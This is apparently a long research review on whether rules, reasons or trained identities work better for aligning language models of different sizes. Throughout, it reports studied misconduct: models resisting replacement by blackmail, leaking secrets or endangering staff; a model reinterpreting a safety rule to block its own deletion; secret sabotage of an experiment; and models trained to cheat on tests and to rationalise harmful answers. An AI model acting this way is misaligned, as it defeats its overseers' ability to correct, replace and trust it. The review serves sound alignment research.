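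The jump also depended on which model wrote the training answers. When a 175-billion-parameter model wrote them instead of the 6.4-billion one, the preference models trained on specific principles showed no significant jump, because even the largest never did very well. Kundu and colleagues tentatively suggest that two answers from a large model are less likely to differ in meaning than two from a small model, and may differ only in phrasing, so the feedback model has less basis for choosing between them.

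Training has improved since 2023, so a model with 175 billion parameters would be more capable now than it was then. The 22-billion-parameter threshold for moral self-correction fell within about a year, and the 175-billion threshold has probably fallen too.

### One large reader, many learners

The preference models varied in size, but the feedback model always had 175 billion parameters. A preference model with 6.4 billion parameters had to find a pattern in tens of thousands of choices that the far larger model had already made, without working out for itself what was best for humanity. The experiment therefore shows how well small models learn from judgements based on general principles, but not how well they apply those principles themselves.

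The small preference models may have struggled because general principles lead to a more complicated pattern of choices. An answer that expresses a desire for power often contains recognisable words, whereas the kind of answer that is best for humanity may be quite different from one question to the next.

Kyrychenko and colleagues offer some evidence about small models. They had the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 choose between pairs of answers according to each of 185 principles, and compared its choices with people's preferences. They sorted the principles into six groups, one of which contained the nine about the good of humanity. Principles in that group raised the odds of agreeing with people by 63% compared with guessing. The figures for all six groups ranged from 39% to 86%, so this small model used these general principles about as well as most others.

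However, a model can agree with people without applying the principle it is given. In a separate check with questions written to test particular principles, the model picked the intended answer 90% of the time. When the researchers swapped in a principle meant for a different question, it still picked that answer 77% of the time. They explain that many principles also applied to the other questions. But a model with a general sense of which answer is better could get much the same result while paying little attention to the principle.

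The 2023 experiment is also limited because not all of its models are comparable. Kundu and colleagues trained two series of preference models on the general principles. The "special" series used the same questions and answers as the models trained on specific principles, so any difference from those models comes from the wording of the principles. The "general" series used 97,706 questions about a wider range of traits, so it could also differ because of the questions. Both series improved sharply between 52 and 175 billion parameters.

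### Harms that nobody listed

The threshold didn't apply to ordinary harmfulness, such as toxic or unethical answers. Kundu and colleagues tested this with 500 pairs of answers for which four crowdworkers had agreed on the less harmful one. Models trained on general principles did better than those trained on specific ones, and did rather well even at smaller sizes. The largest model trained on general principles outperformed a model of the same size trained on people's judgements of helpfulness and harm.

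The training questions were about traits such as wanting power, so this test was close to out-of-distribution. A model can use a principle about human welfare to judge an insult, but not one about self-replication. The specific principles did slightly better on the traits they named, and the general ones did better on harms that no specific principle mentioned. Whether the developer had foreseen the problem seems to have mattered more than the model's size. This is consistent with Askell and Carlsmith's argument that people who write rules often fail to anticipate a situation.

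As the models trained on specific principles grew and got better at detecting the five traits, they became less accurate about ordinary harm. The "special" series, trained on general principles, followed a similar trend, and Kundu and colleagues think the shared questions and answers may explain the similarity. If so, the narrow range of questions probably caused the decline and the wording of the principles had little to do with it, so the decline is weak evidence that specific principles are bad for strong learners.

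The researchers also trained complete assistants with 175 billion parameters. One learned from the general principles and from people's judgements of helpfulness. Crowdworkers found it about as helpful and nearly as harmless as an assistant trained on the original harmlessness principles, and it expressed much less desire for power or survival. Another, which learned from the general principles alone, became evasive after about 250 training steps and often began its answers by saying it wasn't designed to discuss such things.

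Because these assistants were all the same size, they don't show whether the best wording depends on capability. They do show that a strong model can learn much of the intended behavior from very little guidance, though developers then have less control over it. Caputo draws the same conclusion, noting that specific principles allow developers to steer a model more precisely. Kundu and colleagues call it a "potentially huge problem" that the general approach leaves the model to decide what is good for humanity. The model's interpretation will depend on the culture and period its training text came from.

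### Small open models

Researchers outside Anthropic have since tried Constitutional AI on much smaller models. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) puts the minimum size for the method at about 50 billion parameters. Below that, it argues, a rewritten answer may comply with the constitution but is often less coherent than the original. Results from models with 7 to 9 billion parameters are more mixed than the survey suggests.

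Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 in two stages. In the first, the model criticised and rewrote its own answers. In the second, the much more capable GPT-4o chose between answers. The success rate of harmful requests fell from 71% to 42%. The model's average conversation score also fell, from 6.05 to 5.46 out of 10, mostly because its second reply in each conversation got worse.

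The trained model sometimes ended an answer by repeating polite closing lines. Zhang traced this to the first stage, in which many of the rewritten answers contained strings of repeated emojis, and the small model had learned the repetition. Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter model didn't have this problem, so Zhang concludes that self-improvement emerges only in larger models.

That conclusion goes beyond the evidence, because Zhang didn't train a larger model, and Anthropic's also differed in pretraining, data and reinforcement learning method. Removing the emojis before training, as Zhang recommends, might have prevented the collapse. Large models can also develop problems from this kind of training. When Bai and colleagues trained theirs for too long, it added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to many answers. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations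 of Cryptography to AI* (2026) nevertheless cites the Llama result as evidence that synthetic data can make smaller models collapse.

In *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, Chacón Menke and Tan (2025) tested only the critique and rewriting steps, without training. They took four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, disabled their tendency to refuse, and gave them 90 harmful requests. The two models based on Llama made their answers much safer. Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 often failed to identify the harm, and some critiques suggested ways to improve a harmful answer.

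General capability doesn't explain the difference. On a broad knowledge test, Gemma and Qwen scored about 71% after the change, while the two Llama models scored 68% and 56%. The Llama model that scored 56% was a version trained to reason, and it reduced harm the most. Disabling refusals had also damaged some models more than others. Qwen's accuracy on a set of simple moral questions fell from 74% to 54%, close to guessing, while the Llama models lost less than one percentage point.

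Gemma and Qwen could still recognise most harmful content in multiple-choice questions. Chacón Menke and Tan infer that these models had the relevant knowledge but failed to use it when writing critiques. A small model may therefore apply principles better in the second stage of Constitutional AI, where it only has to choose between two answers, than in the first, where it has to write critiques.

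*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that self-correction works worse when the critic shares the blind spots of the model it is correcting, especially in smaller models. If so, some failures in small models come from using one weak model as both reader and learner, and a separate, stronger reader could prevent them.

Small models can learn different behaviour from different constitutions. Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Preferences*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on two lists of ten principles. One list, derived from people's choices between answers, dealt largely with style. The other also drew on people's stated values and the reasons they gave for their choices, and put more emphasis on ethics and safety. The two trained models scored almost the same on tests of knowledge and social bias. But on 100 provocative prompts,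 the model trained on the style-focused list made harmful or violent suggestions in 37% of its answers, compared with 11% for the other. Because the lists differed in content, we can't infer from this gap which form is better, but it shows that standard benchmarks can miss a large effect of the constitution.

Kyrychenko and colleagues come closest to repeating the comparison of specific and general principles in a small model. Their model with 58 principles beat the baseline in 57.7% of comparisons on a principle against wanting power, but in only 24.7% on a principle about putting humanity first. They suggest that models follow specific prohibitions more easily than abstract ideals.

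The training may just have made the model more cautious. That would explain why it won 62.0% of comparisons on a principle about not giving medical advice but only 25.7% on one about answering in a friendly way. Friendliness isn't especially abstract, and the model also won only 34.7% of comparisons on a fairly specific principle against racist, sexist and otherwise discriminatory answers.

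## Training on rules with and without their reasons

Kundu and colleagues compared specific principles with general ones, but neither set came with reasons. In 2026, several teams trained models on specifications that included reasons. Most compared different forms of specification on models of only one size, so their results are better evidence about whether reasons help than about which models benefit.

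### Documents before conversations

Example conversations show a model what to do, but often not why. Suppose that in every example an adviser declines to discuss a client with the client's brother. The model could learn that clients need to speak freely, that brothers can't be trusted, or just that it should refuse. All three lessons fit the examples, but they lead to different behaviour when the client's doctor asks about the client.

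In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tried to teach a model the reasons for its specification before ordinary fine-tuning on example conversations. They first trained it on synthetic documents, such as internal memos, blog posts and case studies, that discussed what the specification required and why.

In their simplest experiment, Li and colleagues used conversations that expressed cheese preferences, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. These preferences could come from a taste for affordable things, a taste for American things, or no wider value. The researchers wrote a specification for each of the first two explanations and trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1-8B on documents about each one. They then trained both copies on the same cheese conversations. The copy given the affordability explanation went on to prefer cheaper items in art, transport and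 fashion, while the copy given the American explanation took more pro-American positions on economics and culture. Copies trained only on the documents showed these values less strongly.

According to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*, the documents had to present the behaviour as a consequence of the value. Including both in the same training data wasn't enough. For the confidentiality norm, the documents would need to say that the adviser turned the brother away because clients hold back when they expect gossip. It wouldn't be enough to describe a discreet adviser who also cares about clients.

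So a model with 8 billion parameters can use a reason to generalise from examples, at least when the subject is cheese. But the effect isn't dependable. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* repeated the experiment as closely as the published materials allowed on six open models. For each model and each value, the researchers calculated

(T₁₁ − T₀₁) − (T₁₀ − T₀₀),

where T is how strongly the model expresses the value. The first subscript is 1 if the model trained on the documents, and the second is 1 if it trained on the cheese conversations. This is the interaction between the two kinds of training. It is positive if the documents changed what the model learned from the cheese, and zero if they only made the model more patriotic directly.

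Of the 12 results, six were clearly positive, one was marginal and five were not significant. Llama had the largest effect for American values (0.16) and none for affordability (−0.04), while Mistral's Nemo had the largest effect for affordability (0.20) and none for American values (0.01). The researchers trained each version only once, so some of this variation may be due to chance. Even so, a developer couldn't count on the method working for a particular model and value.

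### Two models with 32 billion parameters

Li and colleagues then tested the method on agentic misalignment, using scenarios in which a model runs a company's email and learns it may be replaced. The model can prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking company secrets or endangering an employee. The training conversations were single exchanges without tools, so this was an out-of-distribution test.

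The specification for this experiment explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgement, and why a model that knows little about its situation shouldn't decide that the end justifies the means. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The table shows how often the models took a harmful action.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither documents nor conversations | 68% | 54% |
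| Conversations with written-out reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then the same kind of conversations | 5% | 7% |

The middle row is based on deliberative alignment, an OpenAI method that trains a model to reason about its specification before it answers. Li and colleagues used only the method's supervised fine-tuning stage, so they didn't show that documents work better than the full method.

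Models trained on 41 million tokens of the documents needed 10 to 60 times fewer example conversations to reduce misalignment to a given level. Qwen3 came close to zero misalignment without any documents when it trained on the largest set of conversations with reasoning, up to 80,000 of them.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* measured the released models again and got similar figures, 3% for Qwen2.5 and 11% for Qwen3 with both kinds of training. The researchers also retrained the models with some of the conversations replaced by ones that broke the specification. When they replaced 2%, misalignment in Qwen2.5 rose from 6% to 31%, compared with 65% without the documents. At 20%, it returned to its original rate. Qwen3 returned to its original rate only when 80% of the conversations broke the specification. The two models have the same number of parameters, so something else, such as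 their earlier training, must account for the difference.

None of this isolates the effect of reasons. The 68% comes from a model without the documents and the 5% from a model with them, and the documents contained rules and a good deal of philosophy as well as reasons.

### Five rules written three ways

A separate experiment by Li and colleagues did isolate it, and came closer than any other study to comparing a rule list with reasoned principles in training. They wrote three specifications around the same five rules. The first stated only the rules and what they required. The second added the values and motivations behind each rule. The third split each rule into many subrules, and was as long as the second. For a confidentiality rule, the second would explain why clients need to trust an adviser, and the third would have separate subrules for visits, documents, family members and so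 on. They midtrained and fine-tuned both Qwen models on each version, using the same amount of training text.

Reasons and subrules both reduced misalignment compared with the bare rules. The researchers also read the models' reasoning and counted cases of what they call policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets its safety rules to justify doing harm. In an example from The Decoder, a model describes its own deletion as an irreversible action and concludes that a rule against irreversible actions requires it to prevent the deletion.

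| Specification | Policy misuse, Qwen2.5-32B | Policy misuse, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Five bare rules | 20% | 6% |
| Rules with subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with reasons | 2% | 0% |

The last two rows give the fairest comparison because their specifications were equally long. The bare rules were shorter, so there was less to cover in documents about them, and repetition in those documents may explain some of the bare rules' disadvantage.

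Explanations made rationalising rarer in both models. This counts against one of the arguments for firm rules, which is that a model can rationalise more easily if it knows the reason for a rule and can ask whether that reason holds today. When a rule has no stated purpose, a model may be free to invent one, as in the deletion example. The results don't show what would happen in a much more capable model, which might be better at finding flaws in the reasons.

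The ranking was the same in both models, with reasons doing better than subrules and subrules doing better than bare rules. Which model gained more from reasons depends on whether the gain is measured in percentage points or as a share of the policy misuse that remained under bare rules. Reasons reduced misuse by 18 percentage points in the older model, Qwen2.5, and by 6 in the newer one, Qwen3. Those reductions were 90% of the misuse in Qwen2.5 and all of it in Qwen3.

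More importantly, both models have 32 billion parameters. They come from neighbouring generations, so they differ in capability, but only by a tiny part of the range between the weakest and strongest models. The experiment shows that form matters at one size, but it can't show whether the best form changes with size, which it wasn't designed to test.

The Decoder also reports that, in the midtraining experiments, concrete guidance in the specification worked better than general principles such as "behave like an ethical human". Adding reasons to specific rules helped further. Kundu and colleagues similarly found that specific principles worked slightly better than general ones on the traits the specific principles named, even in the largest model.

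The study covered one kind of misalignment and didn't test whether the effects survive reinforcement learning.

### Good conduct with more or less explanation

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to stop Claude from blackmailing people or sabotaging research in scenarios like those above. Most of the experiments started from Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5 or their base models.

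The first experiment was to train Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts of situations very similar to the test, in which the model could have done harm but didn't. This lowered the misalignment rate only from 22% to 15%, averaged over three kinds of scenario.

The team then regenerated the transcripts with extra instructions in the prompt and removed those instructions before training. The most effective instructions told the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, to be open about its uncertainty, and to argue against rules it found unjust but leave the final decision to people. The model behaved well in both sets of transcripts, but it discussed its ethical obligations at more length in the second. Training on the second set reduced misalignment to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data.

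Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions. The experiment only partly supports this, because the extra instructions also contained norms, such as being transparent and deferring to people, that the first set of transcripts may have shown less often. The first set also included some reasons. In one transcript, the model refused to sabotage a rival system, saying that doing so would compromise its integrity and might create unpredictable risks. A stricter test would delete the explanations from the second set and leave the conduct unchanged.

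The researchers also wanted training data unlike the test, so that a good result would be more likely to carry over to other situations. They wrote conversations in which a user faces a dilemma and asks Claude for advice. In one, a security architect for a power grid asks whether software should be able to disconnect more of the network without waiting for human approval, because attackers exploit the delay. Claude recommends finding out why an earlier automated response cut off 47,000 customers, suggests ways to speed up approval, and declines to name a threshold for automatic disconnection because that decision belongs to the people responsible for the grid.

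Training on three million tokens of this advice worked as well on the misalignment test as training on about 85 million tokens of the transcripts that resembled the test. The model trained on advice also did better in a broader automated audit. It applied something it had learned from advising people when it faced being replaced itself, as we would expect if it had learned the reasons behind good conduct.

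However, this result depended on revising the answers, not just on including explanations in them. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude reread each conversation alongside the relevant part of its constitution and rewrote the answer to fit that part better. Without this step, misalignment was 19%, hardly better than with no training. The unrevised answers were also advice on ethical dilemmas, written under instructions to follow the constitution, so either their reasoning was worse or they followed the constitution less closely. The quality of an explanation therefore seems to matter at least as much as its presence.

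Kutasov and colleagues also trained on documents about the constitution, much as Li's team did, along with fictional stories about well-behaved AI. A large set of these documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although none of them were about blackmail. Kutasov's team didn't try a version of the documents without the constitution's reasons, so this result, like the fall from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5, doesn't show whether the reasons helped.

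In a small Claude model, the benefits lasted through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. OpenAI had less success with different material. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes training a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents, including stories and mock news articles, in which AI systems choose the right action and the text explains why. After further training in mathematics and coding, the model behaved no better on average as an agent than a model trained without the documents. It did somewhat better on conversational tests, but so did a model trained on documents about AI systems behaving badly. This shows that training on good reasons isn't always enough, but it doesn't contradict Anthropic's result, because OpenAI didn't use documents about a specification and deliberately left out safety training.

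Kutasov and colleagues write that they "don't have systematic evidence about how these methods scale" with model capability. Anthropic has used the techniques on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5 and seen improvements, but those models also differ from earlier ones in many other ways. The researchers have seen no sign that the techniques become less effective in more capable models, but they say this could still happen.

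### Short lists and fuller documents

Google DeepMind's interpretability team adapted these methods to Gemini 3 Flash in June 2026. Their first specification was a short bulleted list of good traits. The larger Gemini 3.1 Pro turned each trait into a scenario, responded to the scenario with the trait in its prompt, and revised the response. The team trained Flash on the results without including the list.

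Fine-tuning on these conversations improved behaviour on all four of the team's safety tests, including one for agentic misalignment and one for whether the model, acting as a therapist, would agree with a client's delusions. Midtraining on documents helped on most of the tests, but only after weeks of failure. Early versions of the model could name the traits when asked but didn't reliably show them in conversation.

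The team suspects that the short list was part of the problem. When every training example is written to display a trait, a model can learn to display it everywhere. In one case, the researchers wanted Flash to ask for clarification when a request was unclear, and it began asking for clarification of "What is 1+1?". Each example was reasonable, but none showed a situation where the trait was out of place. The document that worked best explained how to weigh the traits against each other and when not to follow them.

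This is a plausible argument for including reasons, since a model can use the reason clarification is useful to identify cases where it isn't. But the researchers changed many things between their failed and successful attempts, including how they planned and criticised the documents, and they didn't test the fuller specification separately. That specification was also longer and included explicit exceptions, so forty well-chosen exceptions without reasons might have worked equally well.

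### When reasons made little difference

The main evidence on the other side comes from *It's Just a Small Weapon* (November 2026), in which Khursheed, Morris and Roger trained gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model with about 20 billion parameters, on three constitutions with the same five rules. The rules were to avoid harm, be honest, never cheat on an evaluation, prefer certain cheeses and favour America. One constitution gave no reasons. Another said that the rules were binding because the constitution assigned them. The third derived the other four rules from the one about America. In it, for instance, the model avoids harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world trusting American AI.

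The models learned these justifications. When asked to explain a choice, the model with assigned rules cited its constitution, and the model with the third version cited American interests. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward the models for breaking a rule, for example by answering harmful requests written as math problems.

All three models gave harmful answers at similar rates. Halfway through this training, they did so for 60% of such requests on average, compared with 82% for a copy of gpt-oss-20b that had never learned a constitution. By the end, their rate was nearly as high as that copy's. A model whose constitution lacked the rule against harm took about as long to reach that point, so the rule didn't cause the delay. Rewards for cheating on coding tasks also taught the models to cheat, whether their rules were merely assigned or based on American interests.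 That test didn't include the bare rules.

Training on rules also made the models more likely to justify the harmful answers they gave. Before 92% of these answers, they wrote that their rules didn't apply, in one case because a homemade knife was "just a small weapon". The copy without a constitution did this before 34% of its harmful answers.

Khursheed and colleagues seem to disagree with Li and colleagues, but model size is an unlikely explanation. Reasons might help only larger models, but the gap between 20 billion and 32 billion parameters is small, and 8 billion were enough for the cheese experiment. The two studies also differ in at least two other ways that could easily matter more.

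The reasons differed in quality. Li's team explained why each rule made sense, but an appeal to America's reputation doesn't help a model judge which requests are harmful, and a model that accepts it could conclude that harm is fine if nobody finds out. The experiment that used this appeal is a good test of whether any reason is better than none, but a poor test of how well good reasons work.

Another difference is that Li's team tested models whose training had consistently supported the specification, while Khursheed's team rewarded violations. Reasons may help a model work out what a rule requires in a new situation without protecting it from the effect of hundreds of rewards for breaking the rule. Before Khursheed's team began rewarding violations, the model with value-based reasons did about as well as the original gpt-oss-20b on an agentic misalignment test, and the other two did somewhat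 worse. This slight advantage for reasons is in the same direction as Li's result.

### Lining the studies up by size

The four studies that varied how much explanation a model received do not form a single experiment on capability, even though they used different models.

| Study | Model trained | What varied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khursheed and colleagues | gpt-oss-20b | No reasons, assigned reasons or value-based reasons | Little difference |
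| Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-32B | Bare rules, subrules or reasons | Reasons best at preventing policy misuse |
| Kutasov and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | Good conduct with less or more ethical reasoning | Misalignment of 15% or about 3% |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3 Flash | Short list or fuller document | Fuller document seemed better |

The smallest model gained least from being given reasons, and both commercial models seemed to gain. This fits the theory that stronger models make better use of reasons. But the studies used different norms, reasons, training and tests, and any of these differences could produce the same order. Anthropic and Google don't publish the sizes of their models, so even which of the two commercial models is larger is a guess. No study found a model that did better with bare rules than with good reasons. Even if the trend is real, the advantage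 of giving reasons grows from about zero, so a developer would have no cause to give weak models rules alone.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* varied model size within one experiment, but not the form of the specification. Models assigned crews to voyages in a fictional port. Some first trained on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter, which has rules for sharing out the work, such as giving priority to the crew with the fewest voyages that year. Others trained on unrelated text. All then received 8,192 examples in which the crew required by the charter was also the cheapest. The table shows how often they chose the charter's crew when a different crew was cheapest.

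| Model | Document tokens | Charter documents | Unrelated text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 50 million | 12% | 9% | 3 points |
| Gemma 3 12B | 50 million | 65% | 22% | 43 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50 million | 62% | 26% | 36 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | 190 million | 75% | 43% | 32 points |
| GLM-4.5-Air (110B) | 190 million | 90% | 37% | 53 points |

The documents had no effect on the smallest model in any amount, so there may be a minimum size for learning a motive this way. Among the larger models, size made no clear difference. The 27-billion-parameter model gained no more than the 12-billion-parameter model from the same amount of text. GLM-4.5-Air gained the most, but it comes from another family and uses only 12 billion of its 110 billion parameters at a time.

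The researchers trained most versions only once, and chance differences between training runs look large. Four copies of Gemma 3 27B trained only on different amounts of unrelated text chose the charter's crew between 26% and 43% of the time, so differences of 10 points between models mean little. Models of every size were vulnerable to contradictory examples. When 2% of the examples favoured the cheapest crew over the charter's, the charter-trained models in the table chose the charter's crew at most 13% of the time.

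A second experiment in the same paper shows how easily the effect of extra training text can be mistaken for an effect of model size. The researchers invented a version of the programming language Python, described its rules in documents, and then gave models examples that demonstrated only half of the rules. They measured how often the models followed the other half. When larger models received proportionally more documents, the rates were 9% with 12 billion parameters, 24% with 31 billion and 50% with 110 billion. When all three received the same 40 million tokens, the rates were 8%, 26% and 11%. Most of the largest model's advantage came from the extra documents. Developers usually train larger models on more text, so a comparison of finished models would not separate the effect of size from the effect of training text.

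The agentic misalignment test also can't be used to compare rules and reasons in much more capable models. Claude Opus 4.5 already scores 0% on it, so there is no room for one form of specification to do better than another. More capable models still misbehave in other situations. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, searched for new failures and found a scenario in which Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged an experiment it objected to in 11 of 20 runs. Comparing rules and reasons in the strongest models would require scenarios like that one.

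Finally, the trained models often learned from a stronger model's interpretation of the reasons. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the documents for gpt-oss-20b, although gpt-oss-20b wrote its own example answers with the constitution in its prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the conversations for Gemini 3 Flash. A weak model that gains from such material may be benefiting from the stronger model's understanding of the reasons. Claude Sonnet 4, however, prepared its own advice data, and the difference between 19% misalignment and about 1% depended on its ability to revise an answer using the constitution. A much weaker model might be unable to do this, in which case reasons would be of little use to it unless a stronger model applied them first.

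## Training a character or identity into models of different sizes

Developers can train an identity into a model instead of putting it in the prompt. Whether this works better in stronger models depends partly on where a model's character comes from.

### The persona selection hypothesis

Pretraining teaches a language model to predict text, most of which people wrote. To continue a story in which David secretly wants the job that his friend Linda is applying for, the model has to keep track of what each of them wants. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that models learn to simulate a huge range of characters this way, including real people, fictional characters and AIs from science fiction. They argue that post-training then selects one of these characters and refines it into the assistant that users talk to. They acknowledge that other researchers proposed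 this hypothesis earlier, and their essay gathers the evidence for it.

Some of that evidence comes from narrow training with surprisingly broad effects. Models trained to write insecure code in answer to ordinary programming questions later expressed a desire to harm people. According to the hypothesis, training on an answer makes the assistant more like the sort of person who would give it, and someone who hides security holes in other people's code is more likely than most to be malicious. When researchers changed the prompts so that the user asked for insecure code, training on the same code no longer had the broad effect, which fits the hypothesis because an obliging programmer would also write insecure code when asked.

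Researchers can also identify directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to traits such as malice, and pushing the activity along one of these directions makes the model express the trait. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that such directions appeared early in the pretraining of a 7-billion-parameter model and stayed stable until the end. This supports the claim that characters come from pretraining, though only for models of about that size.

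If the hypothesis is right, the three forms of specification differ less than they seem to, because the model learns something about the assistant's character from every training example, even one that only enforces a rule. Askell and Carlsmith's example of a model that always recommends professional help illustrates this. An identity framing describes the character directly, while rules and reasons leave the model to infer it.

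### What the hypothesis predicts about size

One version of the hypothesis treats fine-tuning as a way of updating probabilities. Marks and colleagues think this is somewhat too strong, but it is useful for deriving predictions. Suppose training has to select a desired character over one rival. After n examples,

odds after training = odds before training × rⁿ,

where r is how many times likelier the desired character is than the rival to give each answer. If r is 2 and the starting odds are 1 to 1,000, 20 examples raise the odds to about 1,000 to 1. If the starting odds are 1 to a million, the same 20 examples only make the two characters about equally likely. If r is 1, no number of examples can separate them.

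A small model may barely represent an unusual character, such as an old-school adviser. The character would then start with very low odds, so the small model should need more training examples than a larger one to learn it.

But a larger model can also represent more characters that fit the same examples. An adviser who keeps secrets out of decency and one who keeps them to hide a fraud would both turn away a client's brother, so r is 1 on those examples. A small model might not distinguish the two characters, but a larger model could learn the wrong one, and its developer would have to find examples where the two would act differently.

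Selecting the right character doesn't guarantee that the model can play it. Marks and colleagues compare a weak model to an author who believes that water boils at 50°C and therefore can't write a competent chemist. Similarly, a weak model playing a discreet adviser might reveal a secret because it fails to infer that a date gives the secret away.

So the hypothesis predicts that identity framings work better for more capable models, but not that the better method changes with capability. Weak models also make mistakes when they apply rules, and the hypothesis doesn't imply that they make fewer with rules than with an identity.

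The hypothesis could also become less accurate as developers do more post-training, because models may then learn behaviour that doesn't come from any character in the pretraining data. Marks and colleagues find this plausible, but they did not get the impression that the hypothesis became less accurate during 2025, when post-training grew substantially. They also note that pretraining data now contains a lot of text about earlier chatbots, so newer models already have an AI assistant character to build on.

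Studies of personas in models of different sizes give mixed hints. In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), larger models within a family kept to prompted personas better in long conversations, though even the largest had significant gaps between their results with and without a persona. *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities* (2026) tested Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. Personas affected how well models of every size followed instructions, but their effect on reasoning peaked at 7 billion parameters and nearly vanished at 14 billion. *PerMix-RLVR* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers makes a model's performance steadier across personas but can make the model worse at staying in character. The most capable models get a lot of this training, which could make them respond less to an identity framing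 regardless of what they have learned about people.

### Putting the assistant into pretraining

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) appears to be the only study so far that has repeated an identity-training method at two scales. The researchers built the assistant's character into pretraining instead of leaving it to post-training. They inserted short first-person comments into about 10% of the pretraining documents, with a marker before each comment to show that the assistant was speaking. For instance, after a forum post that gives out someone's address, the assistant might write that it wouldn't share such details and cite the article on privacy in its constitution.

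The comments averaged 53 tokens and added only about 0.55% to the training text. The model that read the constitution and wrote the comments had 35 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as the models trained on them.

Minder and colleagues trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and one with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. At each scale they compared five versions. One had ordinary pretraining, one had pretraining that skipped harmful documents, and the other three had the comments throughout pretraining, near the end, or both. All five then had the same post-training on 300,000 conversations in which the assistant answered in the voice of the comments.

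The researchers tested whether models followed the constitution using multiple-choice questions in which only one of four options complied. They also used two-option dilemmas in which at least one option was risky, such as deceiving people or seeking power. The table compares the version that had comments throughout pretraining with the ordinary one.

| | 1.7 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
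|---|---|---|
| Constitution following, ordinary pretraining | 26% | 55.2% |
| Constitution following, comments throughout | 37% | 66.7% |
| Gain on the hardest constitution questions | about 6 points | about 18 points |
| Reduction in risky choices | 2.2 points | 18.2 points |
| Rank of truthfulness among 16 values, comments throughout | 13th | in the top two |

The comments improved constitution following and resistance to jailbreaks at both scales, but the small models still followed the constitution poorly. Guessing would give 25%, so the ordinary small model had learned almost nothing that the test could measure, and 37% is also low.

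In the dilemmas, all five small models took the risky option between 62.7% and 67.0% of the time. They also had similar priorities, with truthfulness 13th and privacy last. The comments changed these results only at the larger scale, and only if they were included from the start of pretraining. Adding them near the end protected against jailbreaks but did not change the model's values.

On dilemmas about accepting correction from humans, however, the larger model with ordinary pretraining did best. A character with firmer values may be more likely to resist changes to them.

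Two more results fit the persona selection hypothesis. Before post-training, the larger model with comments throughout made only 2.8 points fewer risky choices than the ordinary one, but afterwards the gap was 18.2 points. The researchers also removed from the post-training data every conversation that cited one article of the constitution. The model with comments still cited that article, on average 21% as often as before, while the ordinary model never did. The model with comments had learned about the article in pretraining, and post-training had attached that knowledge to the assistant.

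Minder and colleagues call this attachment persona binding. When they post-trained on the original answers to the same prompts instead of answers in the assistant's voice, most of the benefit in the dilemmas disappeared. At the smaller scale, this change raised the average jailbreak success rate from 14–19% to 35–44%, which the researchers count as a replication of persona binding. However, the rate rose in every version, including those trained without comments, so part of the effect must come from the answers in the assistant's voice being safer.

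One variation comes close to testing identity as a way to specify values. The researchers rewrote the comments in the third person and trained another model with 1.7 billion parameters. It followed the constitution only about as well as the ordinary model, so the first-person voice seems to have been essential. But post-training also used the first person, and the third-person comments may have failed only because they didn't match it. Nobody has repeated this comparison in a larger model, so we don't know whether the result depends on capability.

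### Whether two sizes can show a trend

The small models' scores of 37% and 26% on about 680 questions differ by more than four standard errors, so the choice of questions doesn't explain the gap. But the researchers trained each version only once at each scale, and a different random start might have given different scores.

The benefit on the dilemmas grew from 2.2 to 18.2 points, and this growth is probably not due to chance, although it depends on four training runs. If chance typically moves the result of one run by s points, it moves this comparison by about 2s, so growth of 16 points is statistically significant only if s is below about 4. It probably is, because the five small models were within 4.3 points of one another, which suggests an s of about 2 if the method really made no difference at that scale. At the larger scale, both versions with comments from the start made fewer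 risky choices, which also suggests that the growth was real.

Whether size caused the growth is much less clear. The larger model had 1.8 times as many parameters but trained on five times as much text, and presumably on about five times as many comments. Its training used roughly nine times as much computation. Minder and colleagues write that the benefit grows with the "pretraining budget" and don't credit size alone. In the experiment with an invented version of Python, most of the largest model's advantage came from extra documents, and the same could be true here. Training the small model on 500 billion tokens would help settle the question.

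The apparent effect of scale also depends on the measure. Constitution following improved by about 11 points at both scales, which suggests no interaction, but the gain as a share of the remaining errors rose from 15% to 26%.

Two sizes also aren't enough to tell whether the trend is a steady rise, a sudden threshold or a rise that soon levels off. Both models are tiny compared with commercial ones, and the researchers say it is an open question whether the results hold at the scale of leading models. Even if the trend continues, it isn't a crossover, because the comments helped overall at both sizes.

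### Eleven characters in three small models

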